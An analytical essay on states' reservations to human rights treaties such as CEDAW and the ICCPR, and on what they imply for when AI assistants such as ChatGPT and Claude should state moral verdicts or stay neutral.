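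Exceptions on enforcement appear in every field. Thirty-nine parties to CEDAW exclude Article 29(1), the clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice, and 18 of them have no substantive exception. One such reservation shows little about a government's view of women, but the overall pattern is more informative. States with a substantive exception, which limits what they owe women, are over four times as likely as other parties to exclude the clause. Of these 38 states, 21 (55%) exclude it, compared with 18 of the other 151 parties (12%).

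This may only mean that some foreign ministries enter more reservations of every kind. The United Arab Emirates, however, was franker in saying it feared that the clause might let other states bring it to trial, and that "a decision might be handed down against the State in question". This is an objection to being judged, and a state with several unequal laws has more reason to make it.

States can stop resisting a court's jurisdiction and still keep their other statements. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that nine states of the former Soviet bloc, including Russia, Poland and Mongolia, no longer exclude the Court's jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention, but all nine still have their complaint about colonies on file.

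### What the statistical studies found

If reservations measured moral disagreement well, the states that file the most would be the ones that disagree the most. In *Qualified Ratification*, Neumayer (2007) studied six core human rights treaties and found that liberal democracies file more reservations than other states. This fits the account that reservations are a legitimate way to allow for diversity, used most by countries that take human rights seriously. The competing account, that reservations harm the human rights system, predicts that liberal democracies would file fewer.

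His study grouped reservations, understandings and declarations together, and the number of statements does not show how much each one limits a state's obligations. Britain's entry in the CEDAW file deals separately with pensions, survivors' benefits, payments for dependants, discriminatory contracts and adoption, and repeats much of this for five groups of territories. Saudi Arabia's entry has two short points, so a simple count would show it dissenting less than Britain, even though the first point releases it from any term of the convention that contradicts Islamic law.

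In *Reserving Rights*, Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020) looked at the content of the treaties as well as the type of state. They coded ten treaties paragraph by paragraph and classed a provision as demanding if it creates a strong, precise obligation that requires action at home. States were more likely to enter reservations to demanding provisions. The researchers concluded that a country's form of government and legal system do not by themselves explain its reservations, because states also weigh each obligation.

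A vague duty is easier for states to accept because it is hard to prove that a state has broken it. In CEDAW, thirteen states limit Article 9(2), on children's nationality, and a lawyer can check a nationality law against that article in a few minutes. Only about five entries limit Article 5(a), which requires "all appropriate measures" to change conduct based on stereotyped roles for men and women. It is unlikely that more governments disagree about children's nationality than about the roles of the sexes.

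A second version of the dataset, which runs to the end of 2014, contains 1,013 reservations in 77,821 observations, or 1.3%. Each observation is one state's position on one provision, so this figure is not the share of states that made a reservation. If ten states join a treaty with fifty paragraphs and each reserves one paragraph, the rate is 2% even though every state has made a reservation. The researchers also excluded reservations to a treaty as a whole, which are the broadest kind. In later work, they found that states were less likely to join the more demanding treaties, even allowing for reservations. A low rate of reservations may therefore be partly because the states most likely to object did not join.

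Reservations are much more common in human rights than in other fields. Koremenos and Hong, in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, examined a random sample of 234 international agreements and found reservations to 32% of those on human rights, against 13% on security, 2% on the environment and 1% on economics. The human rights figure rests on only 41 agreements. They argue that human rights treaties can work without every country doing exactly the same thing. If one country restricts child labour for everyone under eighteen and another only for those under fifteen, both still prefer this to no agreement. But if two rival powers cut their missiles by different amounts, the one that cut more may wish it had never signed.

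On this account, the difference between fields may only show that governments can tolerate exceptions in human rights treaties but must settle their differences over arms and trade beforehand. It does not show that they disagree more about human rights. Vague wording can also accommodate disagreement, and the drafters of the ICCPR used it for the freedom to change religion. Koremenos and Hong rated 39% of the human rights agreements as vague to some degree, compared with 2% of the economic ones.

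### Courts and legal traditions

Domestic courts also affect which states reserve. In a 2016 study of the ICCPR, the political scientist Daniel Hill argued that states reserve where the treaty's standards are stricter than their own law. In 'Reserved Ratification' (2020), McKibben and Western argue that leaders enter reservations to prevent challenges they expect at home, and that the type of reservation they choose depends partly on their relations with the legislature and the courts.

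If that is right, a leader who controls the judges has less reason to enter a reservation. Suppose two governments both intend to keep a law that lets the police hold suspects for a month without charge. In the first country, a detainee could persuade an independent court to apply the ICCPR, so the government enters a reservation to the article on detention. In the second, judges would be afraid to apply it, so the government joins without a reservation. Both governments disagree with the treaty about detention, but only the first has put its disagreement on record.

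McKibben and Western also found that countries with Islamic law and countries with common law each had more reservations than countries with civil law codes. Common law, which is based on judges' precedents, spread with British rule. Some exceptions in the ICCPR list from the Centre for Civil and Political Rights closely follow legal tradition. Nine states, all once under British rule, limit or qualify the right to compensation for wrongful conviction: Australia, the Bahamas, Bangladesh, Belize, Guyana, Malta, New Zealand, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States. All five Nordic states limit the rule against trying someone again after a final verdict.

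Britain made a reservation to the ICCPR's guarantee of free legal aid in British Honduras because the colony had too few lawyers. After becoming independent as Belize, the former colony joined the ICCPR with a reservation on the same point. These nine governments probably did not each reach their position by separate moral reflection, though views about fairness to defendants may differ between legal traditions.

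Objections to reservations are no more neutral as a measure. A 2022 study by Cody Eldredge and Megan Shannon found that the most frequent objectors tend to have more social influence over the reserving state, measured by shared membership of international organisations. Governments with strong human rights offices also object more. Up to 2014, the Netherlands, Sweden, Germany, Finland and Norway filed the most objections to the core human rights treaties. A high number in the table's objections column therefore partly reflects a few well-staffed ministries in northern Europe noticing the reservation.

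### Exceptions that record no moral disagreement

The Centre for Civil and Political Rights listed 63 states with reservations or declarations to the ICCPR in 2017. Thirteen of them, including Russia, Vietnam and Yemen, did no more than complain about the rules on which states could join, or say that joining did not mean recognising Israel. Other entries are administrative. Belize and Trinidad and Tobago limit the freedom to leave the country by requiring travellers to show a tax clearance certificate first. Japan notes that the Covenant's rule on police unions also covers its fire service.

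Britain, France, Ireland and Monaco made exceptions to CEDAW to keep laws that treat women better than men. Their view of what equality requires is debatable, but it is nearly the opposite of a belief that wives should obey their husbands. A count of substantive exceptions could put both views in the same category.

A reservation may also be counted as the wrong state's disagreement. New Zealand is among the 38 states with a substantive exception to CEDAW only because of a reservation it made for the Cook Islands, on the inheritance of chiefs' titles there. The Cook Islands joined the convention separately in 2006 and has no reservation of its own on file.

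Compilers can introduce further errors. The Centre's table of reservations by article has no row for Article 6 of the ICCPR, because its compilers filed the American reservation on executing juvenile offenders under "capital punishment". Anyone relying on that table would miss the reservation that eleven governments objected to. The list also gives only Pakistan's statement on signing the Covenant and omits the two reservations Pakistan kept in 2011.

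These errors mostly make disagreement look more widespread than it is, and a careful reader can correct many of them by rereading the texts. Errors that make it look less widespread are harder to correct because there is no text to check.

### Disagreement that leaves no reservation

According to the Centre's list, India and nine European countries, including Luxembourg, have a statement on Article 19 of the ICCPR, which protects freedom of expression. Several of the European statements concern broadcasting licences, and others preserve limits on the political activity of foreigners. Judged by reservations alone, Luxembourg would look more hostile to free speech than North Korea, which is a party to the Covenant and allows no independent press but has no reservation to Article 19. Eritrea and Turkmenistan are also parties that allow no independent press and have no reservation to the article.

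Unrecorded dissent occurs when a state rejects a norm without entering a reservation. Breaking a norm does not by itself prove dissent, because an official may jail a journalist to stay in power while believing it is wrong. It is better evidence of dissent if a government openly defends the practice or writes it into law.

Afghanistan is the clearest case. A Soviet-backed government signed CEDAW in 1980, and Hamid Karzai's transitional administration ratified it without reservations in March 2003. Since returning to power in August 2021, the Taliban have kept girls out of secondary school. In December 2022 they closed the universities to women and barred them from working for aid organisations. A law of August 2024 requires women to cover their faces in public and treats a woman's voice as something to conceal when she sings or reads aloud. The Taliban say that they respect women's rights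 within Islamic law, so they are defending these rules as right rather than excusing them.

No party to CEDAW has a standing reservation that names Article 10, on equal education, but this does not show that every party accepts a girl's right to schooling. Afghanistan is a party, and the Taliban have banned girls' schooling beyond the primary years. They could not easily put their disagreement on record, because Afghanistan can no longer add a reservation if any party objects, and CEDAW has no withdrawal clause.

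The missing reservation has one practical effect. Because Afghanistan never excluded Article 29(1), other parties can use the procedure against it. They must first try to negotiate. If that fails, either side can request arbitration, and if they cannot agree within six months on how to organise it, either can go to the International Court of Justice. In September 2024 Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands announced that they were starting this process, which is awkward because they must seek talks with a government they do not recognise. France could not have brought such a case, because its own exclusion of Article 29(1) also releases other parties from the procedure in disputes with France.

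In July 2025 the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, separately issued arrest warrants for the Taliban's supreme leader, Haibatullah Akhundzada, and their chief justice, Abdul Hakim Haqqani, accusing them of persecuting girls and women. Neither a judgment nor a conviction would change Afghanistan's entry in the CEDAW file.

Afghanistan is an extreme case, but other states have also kept unequal laws without a reservation. Mali joined CEDAW in 1985 and filed none. In 2009 its parliament passed a family code that gave wives more equal rights, and tens of thousands of people protested in Bamako. The president sent the code back, and the version that became law in 2011 requires a wife to obey her husband. In 2018 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found that parts of the code violated CEDAW, among other treaties. The protests and the code are good evidence of dissent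 in Mali, but neither appears in the treaty record.

Yemen's only reservation to CEDAW excludes the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It is still written in the name of the People's Democratic Republic of Yemen, the socialist state in the south that joined the treaty in 1984. North and south united in 1990. Two years later the new state adopted a family law that obliges wives to obey their husbands, but it has not added a reservation about wives' obedience.

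### States that never joined

According to the United Nations file of March 2026, six UN members are not parties to CEDAW: Iran, Palau, Somalia, Sudan, Tonga and the United States. About 500 million people live in those countries.

A country can stay out of a treaty even when its government or parliament is willing to join with reservations. In 2003 Iran's parliament voted to join CEDAW subject to Islamic law, but the Guardian Council, the clerics and lawyers who review legislation, blocked the bill. Sudan's transitional cabinet approved joining in April 2021 with reservations to Articles 2, 16 and 29(1), but the army seized power that October. Tonga's government announced in 2015 that it would ratify with reservations, then suspended the plan after protests led by churches. In each case, opponents either blocked the plan or removed its supporters from power before they could finish, so no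 reservation records the more hostile position.

The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended CEDAW in 1994 and 2002, both times with conditions, but the full Senate never voted on it. Some opponents feared that the convention would promote abortion, and others did not want an international committee commenting on American family life. Had the Senate consented, the conditions would have shown which of these concerns the government took up. We can infer less from Palau's absence, because its very small administration may never have given the matter priority.

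The table's row on the freedom to adopt a religion probably understates disagreement too, because it omits non-parties. Six states limit Article 18 of the ICCPR, but Brunei, Malaysia, Oman, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined that treaty. All five cite Islamic law in their exceptions to CEDAW, so some or all of them would probably limit Article 18 if they joined the ICCPR. That could raise the count to as many as eleven.

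### What a reservation or its absence can show

A numerical example shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose that 40 of CEDAW's 189 parties reject equality in marriage, but only half of them say so in a reservation. Suppose also that five states that accept the norm enter reservations to Article 16 for technical reasons. That would make 25 reservations, which matches the real number on file. Twenty of the 25 reserving states (80%) would reject the norm, as would 20 of the 164 states that made no such reservation (12%). The rate among all parties would be 21%.

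With these invented figures, learning that a state has a reservation nearly quadruples the probability that it rejects the norm, while learning that it has none reduces that probability by less than half. The actual proportions are unknown, but the imbalance will remain as long as many states that reject the norm enter no reservation and few that accept it enter one.

A specific reservation that gives reasons is the best evidence in the record. In its 1981 reservation to Article 16 of CEDAW, Egypt argued that Islamic law balances the spouses' rights and duties, since a husband must support his wife and in return may divorce freely, while she needs a judge's ruling. Egypt claimed that this arrangement "guarantees true equality between the spouses". One can infer which rule the government was defending and why. One can also infer that it was disputing what equality in marriage means rather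 than rejecting the word "equality", which a simple count of reservations would not show.

Even so, this evidence shows only the view of Egypt's government in 1981, not the views of Egyptian women or Egypt's present leaders. It is also not independent of similar texts elsewhere. When Iraq joined in 1986, it used Egypt's phrase about ensuring "a just balance" between spouses almost word for word, and Morocco made much the same argument in 1993. Governments may sincerely share a view whose wording they copied, but three similar texts are weaker evidence of considered disagreement than three independent arguments would be.

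A vague reservation supports a much weaker conclusion. Pakistan joined CEDAW subject to its constitution, which forbids sex discrimination but also provides for a court that can strike down laws it finds contrary to Islam. Depending on which part of the constitution prevails, the reservation could protect almost nothing or a large part of family law. In its objection, Austria said it could not finally assess whether the reservation was admissible without further clarification. One can infer that Pakistan wanted its own institutions to have the last word, but to find out which norms it disputed, one would have to look at its laws, court decisions and ministers' statements in debate.

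The absence of a reservation is stronger evidence of agreement for some states than for others. Denmark evidently went through the ICCPR paragraph by paragraph, since it limits rules on prisons, public hearings, appeals, retrials and war propaganda. It made no reservation to the paragraph after the one on war propaganda, which covers incitement to hatred, and it does punish racist speech. This is fairly good evidence that it accepted the duty. The United Arab Emirates similarly listed its exceptions to CEDAW article by article and did not include education, and women there attend university in large numbers. Turkmenistan has no reservation to any article of the ICCPR, but its courts are not independent enough for the treaty to cause the government trouble, so the lack of a reservation on free speech is almost no evidence that it accepts the norm.

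## What the record implies for moral verdicts by AI assistants

People ask AI assistants some of the questions that governments have argued over in these treaties, such as whether a wife should be able to divorce as easily as her husband. The companies that build the assistants have to decide when an assistant should give a moral verdict, meaning a plain statement that something is right or wrong, and when it should only describe the competing views.

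### OpenAI's exception for fundamental rights

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, says they should take no stance on most moral questions. If a ChatGPT user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives. OpenAI makes an exception for "fundamental human rights violations". If the user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly state that these are wrong.

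These two examples are easy. No party to the Genocide Convention has claimed that genocide is permissible, and no state has entered a reservation to the ban on slavery by name. OpenAI also has a list of red lines that forbid using its models to facilitate genocide, torture, forced labour or persecution, among other things. The list covers uses of the models, not the opinions they give, but it suggests which violations OpenAI considers beyond dispute. Neither text gives much guidance on divorce or nationality.

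OpenAI wants its models to stay neutral elsewhere because an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It concedes that this may be controversial, since a model may stay neutral on things that some people find morally wrong. When the company introduced this approach in February 2025, The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* objected that a decision to roll back humanistic protections is itself a political stance. OpenAI partly agrees, since it tells its models that refusing to discuss a polarising topic implicitly endorses the status quo. But a model that sets out both sides is still discussing the topic, so the objection is stronger against silence than against a survey of views.

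The wording on genocide and slavery comes from the 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including respect for people's ability to make their own decisions. The blogger thezvi compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the overall approach similar.

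Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new edition still calls for objectivity. Users and developers can explicitly request a particular viewpoint, but the model should not infer such a request from what they would probably like to hear. A model should therefore not soften its answer about leaving Islam merely because the user seems to be writing from Mauritania.

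### Anthropic's move from the Universal Declaration to judgment

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, once relied on human rights texts more directly. Its 2023 constitution, a list of principles for training the model, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One principle was to prefer the answer that most discouraged torture and slavery. Anthropic explained that the Declaration seemed one of the most representative sources of human values it could find, and described it as ratified, at least in part, by all 193 UN members. But states do not ratify declarations, and European powers still ruled much of Africa and Asia when the UN adopted this one.

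The company published a very different constitution in January 2026. Yuval Shany, a legal scholar who once chaired the Human Rights Committee, observes that it never uses the term "human rights" (*In Claude We Trust?*, 2026). He acknowledges that it covers some of the same ground, including privacy and equal treatment, but finds other rights missing, such as liberty and freedom of religion. He regrets this because people use Claude all over the world, and many states lack the capacity or the will to regulate it.

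Shany's main example is a dispute over military use. In March 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. Shany thinks that leaving such limits to contract negotiations protects people less well than building "universally accepted protections" into the system itself.

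This is a good argument for firm limits on what a model helps people do, but it supports moral verdicts less directly. Shany notes that international law does not clearly ban mass surveillance or autonomous weapons in all circumstances, so a reference to human rights would not have settled the dispute with the department. The rights he wants to include are also probably not all universally accepted, since several states have never agreed that freedom of religion includes the freedom to leave Islam.

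*Claude's Constitution* explains why Anthropic mostly prefers good judgment to rules. Rules are more predictable and violations are easier to spot, but rules fail in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic also worries that training on a narrow rule could affect Claude's behavior more broadly. If Claude is trained to always recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the user, it may start to act in general as if it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. A rule to list both sides whenever a government disagrees could have a similar effect.

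Agreement among people still matters in Anthropic's approach. The constitution asks Claude to respect basic norms that most humans share, such as opposition to murder, torture and exploitation, and to be reticent about its own opinions on contested political issues such as abortion. Anthropic also thinks that rules make sense where errors would be very harmful or people have a strong incentive to manipulate the model. A fixed verdict against genocide meets this standard fairly well, and better than one on divorce law, since extremists would have an obvious use for a model that could be argued into endorsing genocide.

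Outsiders cannot easily predict or check answers that rely on judgment. A woman in Oman can read OpenAI's rule and complain that the model broke it, but she would find it harder to show that Claude had judged badly.

### What models actually do

A company's guidelines describe what it wants its models to do, and both OpenAI and Anthropic admit that their models do not always follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than a hundred statements from the developers' own guidelines, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

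In *Do LLMs exhibit demographic parity in responses to queries about Human Rights?* (2025), Rafiya Javed and colleagues asked three leading models about the rights of different national and social groups, and measured how often the models hedged or failed to affirm a right. All three did so more often for some groups than for others, and these groups were largely the same across models. Rewording the questions did not remove the difference. So even if a company has a sound rule about which rights deserve a plain answer, its model may give that answer for one group and hedge for another.

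*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested eleven models in eight languages on 1,152 invented scenarios based on 24 articles of the Universal Declaration. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more often than limits on civil and political ones. They also endorsed limits more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian, and instructions in the prompt could change their answers considerably. Some of the limits may have been reasonable, since rights do conflict in emergencies, but the language of a scenario doesn't make a limit more or less reasonable. A policy of neutrality or of giving verdicts therefore can't explain the differences between languages.

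### Ten questions under three rules

Suppose a company wants to replace the vague phrase "fundamental human rights" with something a model can apply. It could use the treaty record in three ways.

- Under a treaty rule, the assistant gives a verdict wherever one of the main human rights treaties states the norm.
- Under a veto rule, it gives a verdict only if no party has a substantive exception to that norm on file.
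- Under a threshold rule, it gives a verdict unless the share of parties with an exception passes a set level, such as 5% or 10%.

The table applies these rules to ten questions, using the number of exceptions that name the relevant article. The treaty rule has no column because it gives a verdict on all ten.

| Question | Parties with an exception | Veto rule | Threshold of 5% | Threshold of 10% |
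|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should slavery be legal? | 0 of 173 | Verdict | Verdict | Verdict |
| Should girls have equal access to education? | 0 of 189 | Verdict | Verdict | Verdict |
| Should states execute people for crimes committed under 18? | 1 of 173 (0.6%) | No verdict | Verdict | Verdict |
| Is torture ever justified? | At least 2 of 176 (1.1%) | No verdict | Verdict | Verdict |
| Is genocide ever justified? | 2 of 154 (1.3%) | No verdict | Verdict | Verdict |
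| Should people be free to leave their religion? | 6 of 173 (3.5%) | No verdict | Verdict | Verdict |
| Should the law ban incitement to racial or religious hatred? | 7 of 173 (4.0%) | No verdict | Verdict | Verdict |
| Should mothers pass on their nationality on the same terms as fathers? | 13 of 189 (6.9%) | No verdict | No verdict | Verdict |
| Should the law ban war propaganda? | 17 of 173 (9.8%) | No verdict | No verdict | Verdict |
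| Should wives and husbands have the same rights to divorce? | 19 of 189 (10.1%) | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

The figure for divorce is lower than the total of 25 states that limit any part of Article 16 of CEDAW, because Kuwait, Malta, Micronesia, Monaco, South Korea and the United Kingdom limit only other parts, such as the rules on guardianship and surnames.

The treaty rule wrongly treats everything in a treaty as settled morality. An assistant following it would tell a Danish editor that the law should ban war propaganda, although Denmark had good reasons to worry about how a ban would affect the press. The ICCPR also requires prisons to keep people awaiting trial apart from convicts, which is sensible, but few people would call every breach of that requirement a fundamental violation.

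The company's choice of treaties also matters. The ICCPR allows the death penalty for adults who commit the most serious crimes, while an optional protocol, which only about half of the UN's members have joined, abolishes it. The main treaties state no explicit norm on abortion or euthanasia, so the treaty rule gives the assistant no guidance on either.

The veto rule fails on the easiest question in the table. Under this rule, the assistant could not call genocide wrong, because the Philippines protected the immunity of some officials in 1950 and the United States later defined mental harm narrowly. Neither government thinks genocide is justified. The assistant would also have to stay neutral on executing juvenile offenders because of a reservation that the United States has not needed since 2005. It could still defend girls' education, but only because Afghanistan joined CEDAW without a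 reservation long before the Taliban returned to power. If general reservations also counted, Saudi Arabia's would prevent the assistant from giving that verdict too.

A threshold handles stray exceptions better, but its level is arbitrary and a single state can change the verdict. At 10%, the assistant gives no verdict on unequal divorce. If Niger withdrew its reservation, the share would fall to 9.5% and the assistant would start telling people everywhere that unequal divorce is wrong.

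The question about leaving a religion shows the opposite problem. If Saudi Arabia and four similar states outside the ICCPR joined it and limited its article on religion, 11 of 178 parties (6.2%) would have an exception. An assistant with a 5% threshold would then stop giving a verdict, even though no government had changed its view.

The threshold also gives the Maldives, with about half a million people, the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 19 states with an exception on divorce have about two billion people, roughly a quarter of the world's population. Weighting by population would more than double these states' share, but it would also assume that Indians agree with their government's declaration on marriage, which probably few of them have read.

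### What an exception disputes

None of the three rules depends on the content of the exceptions. An exception can reject a norm or dispute its definition, scope or enforcement, and these need different answers.

An AI assistant can condemn genocide and torture and still explain that states disagree about which acts count as either. Botswana's reservation is no reason to hesitate when a user asks whether torture is wrong, because Botswana agrees that it is. The reservation is relevant if the user asks whether a court-ordered whipping is torture, as are the views of courts and treaty bodies that have considered such punishments.

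The question about religion needs a different split, between whether it is wrong to leave Islam and whether a state may punish someone for leaving. An assistant has good reason to leave the first question to believers, but the second is about what governments may do to people. No state openly argues that the state should punish converts in any of the six exceptions to the ICCPR's article on religion. Mauritania's penal code does make leaving Islam a capital crime, but that gives an assistant no reason to avoid calling it wrong to threaten people with death for their beliefs.

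In the dispute over banning hate speech, each side is defending a right that the ICCPR protects. The United States cited free speech in its reservation, while supporters of a ban cite the safety and equal standing of minorities. An assistant can describe this dispute without implying that either side is indifferent to human rights.

On nationality and divorce, states' reasons vary in quality. Egypt defended its reservation on children's nationality by saying that two nationalities could harm a child's future, and that a woman who marries a foreigner customarily agrees that the children will take his nationality. But a state that wants to avoid dual nationality could let the parents choose either one. Egypt's rule also did not help a child whose foreign father could not or would not pass on his nationality. Egypt changed its law in 2004 and withdrew the reservation in 2008. The Bahamas still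 has a reservation on the same point and gives no reason. An assistant that stayed neutral because 13 states object would give an unexplained exception the same weight as a carefully argued one.

### The case for neutrality

An assistant like ChatGPT answers people in Cairo, Delhi and Stockholm, and often gives them nearly the same answer. A newspaper columnist who condemns Egyptian divorce law is one voice among many, but a system with hundreds of millions of users could shift opinion in countries whose people had no part in deciding what it would tell them. OpenAI's wish to assist humanity without shaping it is a reasonable response to this risk. A user in a reserving state may fairly ask why an American company should settle the moral question.

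An assistant also cannot truthfully say that all governments agree on equality in marriage. Egypt and Morocco set out a different account of fairness between spouses, and India and Israel deferred to religious communities. But this only requires the assistant to be honest about the disagreement. Like a person, it can say that many governments disagree with it and that it thinks they are wrong.

Some philosophers, including David Christensen, hold that if people as well informed and as capable as you reach the opposite conclusion, you should become less confident in your own. Thomas Kelly replies that the disagreement is only part of the evidence, and that you still have to weigh the arguments themselves.

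Even on Christensen's view, reservations carry limited weight. Iraq reused Egypt's wording, so the two texts are hardly independent judgments. Many of the governments that wrote these reservations were also almost entirely male and were defending men's power over women. We usually discount a judge's opinion if he benefits from the ruling, and there is no obvious reason to treat these governments differently.

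The political philosopher John Rawls offers the best support for restricting verdicts to a short list. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that liberal societies should tolerate decent nonliberal societies that respect a small class of urgent rights. His examples include freedom from slavery and the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide, which closely match OpenAI's two examples. He also included freedom of conscience, but did not require it to be equal for every religion.

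However, Rawls wanted his list to help decide when outsiders may pressure a government or even use force against it. Answering a question is a much milder act. Sweden can say in an objection that Oman's marriage law is unjust without having any right to invade. The urgent rights may therefore be a good guide to when an assistant must give a verdict, but a poor guide to when it is allowed to give one.

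### The case against neutrality

Governments do not speak for all of their people. The Taliban have closed secondary schools to girls, but 92% of Afghans in a survey published by UN Women in 2025 said it was important for girls to continue school past the primary level. Most Americans opposed the juvenile death penalty while their government still reserved the right to impose it. An assistant that stayed neutral out of respect for Afghans or Americans would have deferred to officials most of them disagreed with.

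This argument can also favour the reservation. When Tunisia's government withdrew its reservation on inheritance, most Tunisians still wanted sons to inherit more than daughters. A company that cares about what people think would do better to ask them than to rely on their government's position.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with its guidelines, the Model Spec, and it changed some of the text where they did not. A worldwide sample of that size cannot show what Tunisians think about inheritance, and people who broadly agree with a company's guidelines may still disagree about a particular right. Even so, a survey can include women whose governments entered reservations without consulting them.

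Treating dissent as a reason for neutrality would also let a few governments limit what the assistant tells everyone. Under the veto rule, a country of ten thousand people could end the assistant's verdict on slavery by joining the treaty with a reservation to the ban. Other governments would probably object that the reservation was contrary to the treaty's object and purpose. The company would then have to decide whether they were right, which is the moral judgment the rule was meant to avoid.

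The most basic objection is that agreement does not make a moral claim true. In 1750 no treaty banned the slave trade, and several European governments were profiting from it. The trade was wrong then for the same reasons it is wrong now. An assistant that based its verdicts on what states had accepted would have had no grounds to condemn it, and might have used most of its answer to present the traders' side.

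But this also makes treaties weaker support for a verdict. If broad agreement could not justify the slave trade, 189 ratifications do not by themselves prove that CEDAW is right about marriage. A treaty can show that a norm is more than one company's opinion, and the drafting debates can supply arguments on both sides. But if a user asks an assistant why it condemns slavery, it should be able to explain that slavery lets one person own another and control that person's work, body and children, and not just cite the treaty that forbids it.

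### Stating the norm and its exceptions

An assistant can take a middle course by stating the norm, naming the governments that have made exceptions to it, and explaining their reasons. OpenAI recommends something similar in an example about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions criticism that some rulings do not meet international human rights standards. OpenAI rejects an answer that says modern courts should probably replace them.

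It is fair to describe the jirga as an institution in terms of social cohesion, but this works less well for some of the things jirgas have done, such as ordering a family to give a girl in marriage to settle a feud. A user who asks whether that is wrong is asking about the girl, so an answer about social cohesion would miss the point. The assistant should say plainly that it is wrong to force her to marry.

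On the question about divorce, the assistant could explain that CEDAW gives husbands and wives the same rights, but that about one party in ten, including Egypt, India, Israel and Singapore, has an exception covering divorce. It could then give Egypt's argument that a husband may end the marriage freely because he has a duty to support his wife. It should also give the reply that the wife never had the chance to refuse this bargain and is bound by it even if she supports herself.

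The assistant could stop there, which would give the user more to think about than a bare verdict or a vague remark that cultures differ. It could also add that unequal divorce is unjust, because one spouse can end the marriage at will while the other must persuade a judge. Adding that judgment seems better if the user has asked for one, since the reply to Egypt is strong and the assistant has already said who disagrees. On hate speech, stopping without a verdict seems better, because the evidence does not settle how far the law should go and each side is protecting something of value.

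An AI assistant would be mistaken to survey governments' positions on genocide or slavery, even if it ended with a verdict. A user who asks whether slavery should be legal does not need to hear about Samoa's rule on customary work first. Listing exceptions that do not defend the act could suggest a disagreement that does not exist.

The middle course also depends on accurate facts, and the treaty files can mislead an AI assistant as easily as a person. An answer based on the text alone would include the American reservation on executing juvenile offenders but omit that the practice has ended. An answer about divorce might also name only Muslim countries and leave out India, Israel and Singapore, which would make the disagreement look more religious than it is.

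Local law could override any of these approaches. OpenAI says that adapting ChatGPT to a place should not override the Model Spec's firmer rules, with an exception for legal compliance. The government of Mauritania or Qatar could demand that ChatGPT stop telling users it is wrong to punish people for leaving Islam. OpenAI has committed to being transparent if local laws lead it to change its models' behaviour significantly, especially where fundamental rights may be at stake. Users in those countries should then at least learn that ChatGPT withheld the verdict because of the law, not because of the strength of the arguments.
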